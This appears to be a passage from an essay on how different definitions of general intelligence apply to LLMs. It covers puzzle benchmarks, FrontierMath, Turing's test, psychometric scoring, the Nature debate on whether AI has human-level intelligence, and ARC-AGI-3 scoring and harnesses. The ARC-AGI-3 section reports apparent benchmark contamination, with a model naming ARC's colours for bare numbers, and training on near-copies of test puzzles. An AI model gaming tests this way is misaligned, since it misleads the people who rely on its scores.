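On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. This makes sense because one pair can ferry all the others across, one pair at a time, so the solution is long but repeats an easy routine. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. It had little trouble with a boat for two, the kind of puzzle on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed at three pairs, so that failure was not due to a general limit of reasoning models.

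*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows that a harness can keep errors from accumulating. Its system, MAKER, completed Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by splitting the task into single moves and choosing each one by a vote among repeated LLM calls. If, for example, each vote were wrong 1% of the time and errors were independent, a majority of 11 votes would be wrong about 4 times in 10 billion, so an error anywhere in the million moves would be unlikely. But people designed the division into steps, so the result shows reliable execution more than an ability to plan.

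Newer models still had difficulties on their own. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle, such as Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once puzzles passed a certain size, and improvement on one kind didn't carry over to others. They argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually, so an abrupt collapse indicates brittle rules of thumb. But the table above shows that a careful reasoner with a constant 1% error rate would also collapse abruptly. The lack of transfer between puzzles is better evidence for their view. Stronger models have appeared since, so neither result shows how today's best systems would do.

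The replies weakened Apple's interpretation but didn't refute its main observation. The models of 2025 couldn't reliably carry out long, exact procedures in writing. Most people couldn't write out 255 moves without a mistake either, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't reason. But writing a program for Tower of Hanoi is weak evidence of reasoning, because many textbooks include one.

### Mathematics in 2026

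Research mathematics requires almost the opposite, since a problem may need only a few steps, but ones that are very hard to find. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced them with a corrected set of 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set in September. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrections make the two scores hard to compare exactly, but they can explain only part of the rise.

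FrontierMath checks final answers, so the scores don't establish that the reasoning behind those answers was valid. Formal proofs allow the reasoning itself to be verified. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a small program rejects any step that doesn't follow from the rules, so two mistakes can't cancel out unnoticed. Avigad describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined reinforcement learning with Lean and solved three of the six problems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

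In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. Anyone can rerun the checker on those proofs, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. The manuscripts without Lean proofs have weaker support, and OpenAI itself warns that they could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). The same model produced the company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Unless someone outside the company checks such a claim, readers have only the developer's word for it.

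### Is a right answer enough?

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 26/65 into 2/5, also correct, but it turns 16/63 into 1/3, which is wrong. She would get full marks on a test that contained only fractions for which this works. So correct conclusions are evidence of reasoning only if the problems are varied enough that bad methods would fail. FrontierMath's problems make lucky guesses unlikely, but an answer alone can't show which method produced it.

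Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, go further and deny that LLMs make judgements at all. They describe a model's output as a random walk from word to word, in which the same process produces true and false continuations and a conclusion is just where the walk ends. This is a reasonable warning about topics where nobody checks the answers and a plausible answer can pass for a justified one. But it doesn't show that LLMs can't make judgements in general, because a random process can still favour valid steps, and training on checked answers can make those steps more likely. A proof that passes Lean's checker is valid regardless of how the model chose its words.

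But validity isn't enough for intelligence either, since a program can find a valid proof by trying every string of symbols. Newell and Simon's emphasis on avoiding search explains why such a program seems unintelligent. The solution to the domino puzzle impresses us because someone saw which feature of the puzzle mattered. A machine that tried every arrangement would reach the same correct conclusion without that insight.

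The process also matters for a practical reason. Avigad imagines a mayor who asks an AI to design a bridge. Engineers will want to check the calculations, and the town council has to decide whether walkers or lorries matter more. An unexplained design, even a perfect one, doesn't help the council work out what it wants. This is a good argument for building systems that give reasons, but it doesn't show that a system that can't give reasons lacks intelligence, since a chess master can find a brilliant move without being able to explain it.

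Whether reasoning without learning or action counts as intelligence depends on whether reasoning is the goal or a means to something else. Newell and Simon treated it as a means to behaviour that suits a system's ends and adapts to its environment. By that standard, a program that can only prove theorems has one important part of intelligence but lacks others. The General Problem Solver would have searched for the solution to the three-disk Tower of Hanoi again every time someone asked for it. A child who solves the puzzle a few times may notice that moving three disks means moving two, then one, then two again, and then try the same idea with four.

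## Intelligence as human-level performance across many tasks

A researcher can look for control, learning and reasoning in a machine without mentioning people. Under other definitions, a machine is generally intelligent if it does about as well as people at enough different tasks. In Wang's notation, these definitions keep only the condition $A_C \approx A_H$, so what happens inside the machine doesn't matter.

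### Turing's test

The mathematician Alan Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague, so in 1950 he replaced it with a game that could be run as an experiment. A judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. The messages are typed so that voice and appearance don't affect the judgment. The machine does well if judges can't reliably tell the two apart.

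In a discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that Turing's paper hardly mentions intelligence after its title. He also doubts that Turing thought of intelligence as universal in the way that a computer is. Anyone who treats Turing's imitation game as a test of general intelligence therefore needs a further argument.

LLMs can now win the imitation game. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, which the university's Erika Johnson says was much more often than they took actual people for human. A machine can't be more human than a human, so the judges must have relied partly on cues that a machine can imitate or exaggerate. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a similar complaint in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly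 exaggerated* about Eugene Goostman, an earlier chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Judges who believed the story could excuse its poor English.

The game also penalises some abilities. A machine that can multiply two ten-digit numbers instantly has to hide this to pass as a person. Later definitions are based directly on what the machine can do, not on whether it can pass as a person.

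### OpenAI's economic definition

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Such performance is harder to fake than a conversation, because an employer eventually notices bad work. The word "autonomous" rules out a model that needs someone to divide up its tasks and check the results.

The word "most" is less clear. Suppose that caring for people takes 60% of an economy's working hours but earns only 40% of its wages, and a machine can do everything else. The machine can do most of the work measured by pay, but less than half measured by hours. If carers' wages then doubled, the machine's share by pay would fall from 60% to 43%, and it would no longer count as AGI even though it hadn't changed. Much paid work is also physical, so a machine could fail to qualify because it lacked a good hand.

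*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered a cruder criterion, whether an AI can generate $100 billion in profit. The paper objects that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. Conversely, a highly intelligent machine might earn very little if a competitor gave away one just as good.

### Google DeepMind's levels

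In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a scale that separates performance from generality. It has five levels of performance above "no AI":

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
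| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A chess program can be superhuman but narrow. To reach a level of AGI, a system must perform at that level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) notes that Morris and her colleagues placed the leading LLMs of the time at "emerging AGI" and that no deployed system had reached "competent AGI".

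The scale lets researchers describe progress without a single yes-or-no verdict, but in *Do we already have AGI?* Todd finds the phrase "a wide range" vague. The percentiles also depend on which people the machine is compared with. Morris and her colleagues sensibly include only people who have the relevant skill, since a machine that knew a hundred words of Karakalpak would outperform nearly every adult on Earth at the language despite being worse than nearly all its speakers.

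### The psychometric definition

Hendrycks and colleagues replace the "wide range" with a list. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. It has ten areas, each worth 10 points out of 100:

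| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each area contains narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning includes working out a rule from examples and planning a trip that fits several constraints. Storage includes remembering what a user said yesterday. In retrieval, GPT-5 scores 4 out of 6 for producing ideas and words fluently and 0 out of 4 for avoiding made-up facts. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the latest official score is for a model that newer ones have overtaken.

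The definition specifies tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so a developer can't reach 100% by training on a published answer key. But it also means graders have to use judgement and may disagree about the total score.

A score of 100% is also a high bar. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which takes more than a degree. A deaf person would lose most or all of the 10 points for auditory processing, and nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. A machine's score of 90% would therefore be weak evidence that it lacks general intelligence, unless the points it missed mattered more than hers.

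Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. That comparison fits poorly with adding up points, because a sum lets strength in one area fully offset weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative that accounts for how balanced the abilities are.

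The choice of formula makes a large difference. Let $s_i$ be the fraction of the points that a model earns in area $i$. The official score is the arithmetic mean, and one stricter option is the geometric mean:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad \left(\prod_{i=1}^{10} s_i\right)^{1/10}.$$

GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 57%, but its geometric mean is zero because it scores zero on memory storage, one of the ten abilities. A single point for memory storage would raise the arithmetic mean to 58% and the geometric mean to 49%. A missing ability has little effect on the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean exaggerates the first small step towards acquiring it. Neither formula follows from the psychology, so the total depends partly on a decision about how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses.

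### Uneven abilities

Psychologists had a different reason for calling human intelligence general. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in LLMs by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. He rescaled the scores so that all $K$ benchmarks varied equally, then found the single weighted sum of scores that captured the most variation. If $\lambda_1$ is the variation it captures, its share of the total is

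$$\frac{\lambda_1}{K}.$$

For 19 models and 5 benchmarks, $\lambda_1$ was 4.5, a share of 90%. The usual figure for people is 40–60%.

This doesn't mean that LLMs are more general than people. Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, much as ten-year-olds beat five-year-olds at running and spelling, and this alone produces a strong correlation. Krakauer acknowledges the problem and adds that models learn from overlapping data. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released after reasoning models arrived. That would suggest that models are becoming more specialised, but the later figure comes from only four models.

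Correlations also provide no information about an ability that every model lacks, because a test on which they all score zero can't correlate with anything. We rely on correlations whenever we judge people. We assume that someone who solves olympiad problems can remember yesterday's conversation, but with an LLM we have to check. A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* gives another example from early 2026. The statistician Gary Smith asked LLMs to draw a possum and label its body parts, and they drew a decent possum with labels such as "ear" pointing at a foot, a mistake that a person who could draw the animal would never make.

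One such failure doesn't mean that the model understands nothing about animals. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that mental abilities come in degrees and vary among people too, so failing some tasks doesn't show that an ability is absent. This is a good reply to critics who find one puzzle that a model can't solve. It is a weaker reply when the ability is storing new long-term memories, because GPT-5 scored zero on every kind of task that tested it.

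### The argument that LLMs already have general intelligence

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, concluded that the answer is yes. The lead author of this comment in *Nature* is the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, and his co-authors are Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. The argument has roughly four premises:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. It needs breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within them. There is no exact threshold, but people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't.
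2. General intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every domain, a mind that works like a human one, or abilities beyond those of people.
3. We judge whether other people are intelligent by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and we should judge machines in the same way.
4. LLMs already provide as much evidence of this kind as we normally require of people, or more.

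Chen and colleagues divide the evidence for the last premise into three tiers. The first, the Turing-test level, consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert level, includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, the superhuman level, requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues argue that leading LLMs had reached the first two tiers, and that the third can't be necessary for intelligence because hardly any people reach it.

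Judging from behaviour that something is intelligent is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence. If a stranger discusses a novel, proves a theorem and gives sound advice about a leaking roof, general intelligence explains this much better than lucky guesses do.

Chen and colleagues answer several objections by pointing to a person or an imaginary being with the same limitation. LLMs make things up, but people have false memories. LLMs have no body, but we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. LLMs mostly act when asked, but so did the Oracle of Delphi, and a being that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never started a conversation. These examples work best one at a time, because a being with all the limitations at once is much less familiar and our intuitions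 about it are a poorer guide.

### Replies to the argument

Daniel Story, also commenting at Daily Nous, finds an inconsistency between the first premise, which defines general intelligence by what humans can do, and Chen and colleagues' claim that requiring a body is a bias, since humans need bodies for many of their tasks. They could avoid this by explicitly excluding physical tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters to readers who take AGI to mean a machine that can do people's jobs, since a system could have general intelligence as they define it without being able to do those jobs.

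Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who also replied in *Nature*, object that the comment redefines AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that benchmarks can't establish this because developers train models on similar questions. They add that the same behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, for example, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including photographs they had never seen, but this doesn't show that they could reason flexibly about people. In a recent study, LLMs often rated the reliability of news sources as people did. But where the evidence was mixed, people often withheld judgement while the models tended to give confident verdicts.

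The news study supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues' warning about benchmarks better than their claim about the limits of behaviour. The models' overconfidence was a difference in behaviour. A test that recorded only the final ratings would have missed it, but a more thorough test could catch it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an original standard for AGI, but Legg and Hutter explicitly don't care how an agent succeeds. That standard supports the demand for more varied tests, but not an objection about process.

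Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, disputes the third premise. He argues that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as two black boxes that we can compare only by their outputs, when only the human mind is a black box. Engineers built LLMs and know that they work by predicting text. In his view, this mechanism explains the models' behaviour, so we don't need intelligence to explain it. To show that an LLM is intelligent, we would need behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain.

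No machine could meet that requirement, because a complete account of its mechanism would explain everything it does. People would fail it too if neuroscientists finished their work, but nobody thinks that would show people had never been intelligent. Vannacci also overstates what engineers know. They know what training rewards, but not which methods the finished network uses to predict the next word, and some of those methods might deserve to be called reasoning.

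Chen and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the letter. But Bergen had already partly answered it when he told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the objection at Daily Nous. He compares judging intelligence to judging whether a fruit grew on a tree. A glance is enough in a grocery store, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, considering how a machine came about isn't a bias, because any inference to the best explanation should use all the available evidence.

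Probability shows why he is right about this. Let $G$ mean that a system has general intelligence and $B$ that it behaves in some impressive way. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(B \mid G)}{P(B \mid \text{not } G)}.$$

Suppose half of all generally intelligent systems with the right training could solve a set of olympiad problems. If a person without general intelligence had a 0.1% chance of solving them, a person's success would multiply the odds of $G$ by 500. If a machine without general intelligence had a 25% chance, because it had trained on millions of solved problems, its success would only double the odds. The third premise holds only if the ratios are similar for people and machines, and there is no reason to expect that.

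Maudlin goes further and says that no output alone could persuade him, because a lookup table like Block's could produce the same output without any intelligence. The table shows that behaviour can't be the definition of intelligence, at least for anyone who shares the intuition that the table isn't intelligent, but it doesn't show that behaviour is poor evidence, because no such table could exist and so it can't explain what an actual machine does. Testers can also lower $P(B \mid \text{not } G)$ by using problems unlike those in the training data, which makes success more informative. The first two tiers of evidence, taken at face value, don't lower it enough.

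### Skills learned from vast data

Chen and colleagues answer the objection that children learn concepts from far fewer examples than LLMs by saying that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who needed only a year. The two are equally good at chess, but most people would guess that the faster learner would do better at a new game, and on Chollet's definition she is more intelligent. Chen and colleagues can reject that definition, but their chess example gives no reason to reject it.

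If intelligence is performance, the amount of training matters only as a clue to what else the system can do. Elisa Freschi, another commenter at Daily Nous, thinks infants need so much less training than LLMs that they must be recognising patterns, while LLMs rely on volume. The gap is good evidence that they learn differently, but a different way of learning could still produce broad abilities. Some readers at Leiter Reports argue that LLMs only interpolate between their training examples. Another replies that text varies in so many ways that almost any new input lies outside the range of those examples, so the distinction between interpolating and extrapolating is hard to apply.

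A more practical concern is that written data is incomplete. A commenter at Leiter Reports says law professors have found that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because models learn from published opinions, which omit some of the judges' actual reasons. More published opinions wouldn't fix this, but records of what judges do might.

### Average people, experts and humanity

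All these definitions depend on which people the machine has to match. Suppose that a lawyer, a nurse, a programmer and a machine take tests in all three professions:

| | Law | Nursing | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90 | 20 | 20 | 43 |
| Nurse | 20 | 90 | 20 | 43 |
| Programmer | 20 | 20 | 90 | 43 |
| Machine | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The machine has the highest average and beats the average human score in every subject, but it scores below the professional in each one. Someone who compares it with individuals, as Chen and colleagues do, could reasonably call it more general than any of the three people. On OpenAI's definition it isn't AGI, because it doesn't outperform anyone at their own job. But no individual, including the lawyer, outperforms humans at most jobs either. So although OpenAI's definition is a reasonable target for a company that wants to automate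 work, it is a poor account of the general intelligence that people already have.

This explains some of the confusion about whether AGI exists. When Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, Marcus replied that Huang had offered no definition, as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts. Even if both had agreed to define AGI as human-level performance, they would still have had to agree on which humans to compare it with.

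A reader at Leiter Reports thinks that comparing LLMs with individuals is too generous to the machine, which has far more data, memory and energy than any person. He likens it to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and claiming to have achieved flight. The objection is fair if intelligence means efficiency. But if the question is what a machine can do, the cannonball falls short because it can't turn or land, regardless of how much energy it uses.

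Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object to comparing AI with individuals at all, because human intelligence is mainly social and collective. On their view, a machine that outperforms any one person is still a long way from surpassing human intelligence. Chen and colleagues set revolutionary discoveries aside because few individuals make them, but these discoveries become relevant if the comparison is with humanity, which makes them regularly. A fair comparison with humanity would also have to let many copies of a model work together, share results and correct each other, since that is how people make most discoveries.

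## How the choice of definition changes the verdict on current systems

People who share a definition of intelligence can still disagree about whether a machine meets it, because applying the definition requires a test. The ARC benchmark, which Chollet designed to measure skill-acquisition efficiency, is a well-documented example. Its designers have replaced it twice as AI systems improved, and results on the latest version were much of the evidence for claims in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

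### Three versions of one test

ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, consists of puzzles on grids of coloured cells. In a simple puzzle, the examples might show green outlines on a black background, with the black cells inside each closed outline turned yellow in the answer. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles, and that at least one of them solved each puzzle.

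Chollet wanted to prevent machines from succeeding by memory. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, so a machine can't look up the answer or extract it from large amounts of data. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that no AI model made real progress until OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 in late 2024. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. LLMs that answered without reasoning at length still did badly in March 2026.

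ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 and tests longer chains of reasoning. It keeps the grids, but its puzzles combine several rules or use shapes as symbols. For example, a puzzle might include a key in which a shape with two holes stands for red, and the solver has to read the key before recolouring anything. A typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. The best competition entry of 2025 solved 24%.

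The Foundation then moved away from grids because it believed that developers had, deliberately or not, found a new way to memorise them. A developer can ask a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, so a new puzzle is always close to one the model has practised. As evidence, the Foundation cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC puzzles, though it doesn't show how much that training contributed to its score.

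ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. In one, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody explains this to the player, who sees only a 64-by-64 grid of cells and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. To make practice less useful, the designers kept 110 of the 135 games private and made them differ from the 25 public ones. The designers overstate what the games test when they include setting one's own goals. The prompt gives winning as the goal, so the model only has to find out what winning involves.

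### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a level

The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting the actions a player takes on first meeting a level. If the human baseline is $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the printed formula for its score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that takes 30 scores $(20/30)^2$, or 44%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. Squaring the ratio penalizes trying things at random until something works. Testers also stop a model once it has used five times the median human number of actions, so it can't earn a tiny score by finishing a level very slowly.

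A model that beats the baseline gets a small bonus. The paper's text caps the score for a level at 115%, although the formula squares the 1.15 and would allow 132%. At launch, The Decoder reported a cap of 100%, which means the Foundation changed the rule within weeks. The effect on the total is small, because the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first. A model that matched the baseline on four levels and took 30 actions instead of 20 on the fifth would score

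$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 \times 0.444}{15} \approx 81\%.$$

This rule narrows "any skill" to short abstract games and "efficiently" to using few actions. The second change matters because a model could simulate thousands of moves before making one, and only that one would count.

"A human" also has a quite specific meaning in this benchmark. Ten people tried each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the middle result among those who finished it. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two testers completed each game, not that any one person could complete them all. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits if the human figure is low, but one would expect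 a figure well below 100% because the scoring rule gives nothing for unfinished levels and takes marks off everyone slower than the baseline.

### Scores from March to December 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model at the March release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. On 24 July, ARC Prize reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's September scores, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results that the Foundation released on 4 December.

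| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not reported |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

In the same month, four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in the Foundation's competition, and the winner scored 91.25%. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the test's public leaderboard. Nobody would expect a model that small to advise on a lease or plan a holiday. If it can solve a third of the puzzles, a good score alone can't establish general intelligence.

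### What a harness changes

Astra's two September scores differ because of what it could remember between moves. Under the standard harness, the model keeps the notes it writes in its replies but loses its private reasoning, like a chess player who forgets her plan after every move and has to reconstruct it from the board and her notes. The adapter preserves that reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary.

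OpenAI's researchers had noticed the problem in July. The official harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history became too long, so the model lost its early discoveries. When the researchers kept the reasoning and added compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

One odd result from ARC Prize supports their explanation. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with its private reasoning switched off but only 17.5% with a little switched on. Without private reasoning, the model probably did more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness kept. With the adapter, both settings scored above 96%. At least for these games, keeping earlier reasoning helped far more than reasoning longer about each move.

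The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

Whether the score achieved with the adapter should be credited to Astra depends partly on what the adapter contributes. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0.0% on another. That harness apparently supplied a strategy that suited some games, so some of the intelligence came from the people who built it. OpenAI's adapter contains no advice about games and uses features also found in OpenAI's ordinary products. It raised the overall score on the 55 private games that ARC Prize used to test Astra, so it works more like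 added memory than like instruction in how to play. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers can't use the adapter, but they can build their own, as Google's December score shows.

ARC Prize also has a reasonable case for the standard harness, which allows a fairer comparison between models because it gives them all the same conditions. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to cope with those conditions by deciding for itself what to write down. That is a useful skill, since a job that lasts a year will outgrow any memory a developer supplies. But the human testers kept their memories between moves, and nobody would measure a person's intelligence by erasing her thoughts every few seconds, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people.

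Bennett argues that software has no abilities apart from the system that runs it, which supports the same conclusion. A set of weights on a disk can't play anything. Asking how intelligent Astra is requires specifying a harness, much as asking how fast an engine is requires specifying a car.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It looks less efficient by other measures. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $12.78 per game they attempted, which makes a person about 27 times as efficient by cost. ARC Prize adds that most of a tester's fee pays for their time, and that electricity equal to the energy their brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Anyone who defines intelligence as efficiency therefore has to say which resource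 counts, since Astra was more efficient than people in actions but not in money or energy.

### The September claims

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch on 3 September that people might look back on this as the time when AGI was created. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said in an interview. Huang then announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold. Marcus made the same complaint about Huang.

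The society, which represents AGI researchers, therefore compared Astra with tests researchers had already proposed. It found strong results on some and no direct evidence on others. It also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem appeared within days of the claims, but a more capable internal model produced it, and Astra only helped formalise and check it.

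One of these tests comes from a bet that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made at the end of 2024. They listed ten tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, turning published proofs into formal ones, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video game task, and Astra's work on Navier–Stokes is relevant to the proofs, but neither amounts to passing the task as written. The list's great advantage is that Marcus and Brundage fixed it before anyone knew what Astra could do. However, it is too strict as a definition, since hardly any human could do eight of the ten.

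ARC Prize, whose test produced the headline figure, refused to conclude that Astra was AGI. Its co-founder, Mike Knoop, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike the real world. ARC Prize did accept that Astra had reached human efficiency on its measure, and admitted that it had expected efficiency to separate people from machines for longer. Its refusal is consistent with its definition, because acquiring skill in small games as efficiently as people do falls far short of acquiring *any* skill that efficiently.

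Other researchers thought the claims came too late or too early. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that AGI arrived with the first LLMs, years before Astra. He separates generality from level of performance, as Google DeepMind's scale does. He considers an early LLM general, though barely articulate, because people could ask it to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first. Chollet's formula gives Bach's objection some support, because it counts prior knowledge and experience against a system.

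Goertzel says that Astra does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is a strange objection to a claim of human-level intelligence, because a system that could do everything Goertzel can would easily qualify. The objection works only if he means that Astra can do just part of what he can, and that the missing part is creativity.

### One system under several definitions

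The table applies the definitions from the earlier sections to Astra. The verdicts are judgements from the published evidence, not official results.

| Definition | Main evidence | Likely verdict | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | With the adapter, it explores games and corrects its actions, usually in fewer moves than people need | Intelligent to a high degree when connected to something it can act on | Physical movement, and disturbances that don't wait for its next move |
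| Reaching goals in many environments | High scores in 55 unfamiliar games | High, but Legg and Hutter set no threshold for a yes or no | Nearly all other environments |
| Wang's adaptation | It learns during a game, but its weights normally stay fixed | Adapts within a task, but falls short over longer periods | Months of continuous learning under time pressure |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels | Passes on actions, but uncertain or worse if training counts | Skills outside small games, and how much its training resembled the test |
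| Reasoning | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Yes, in mathematics | Questions whose answers nobody can check |
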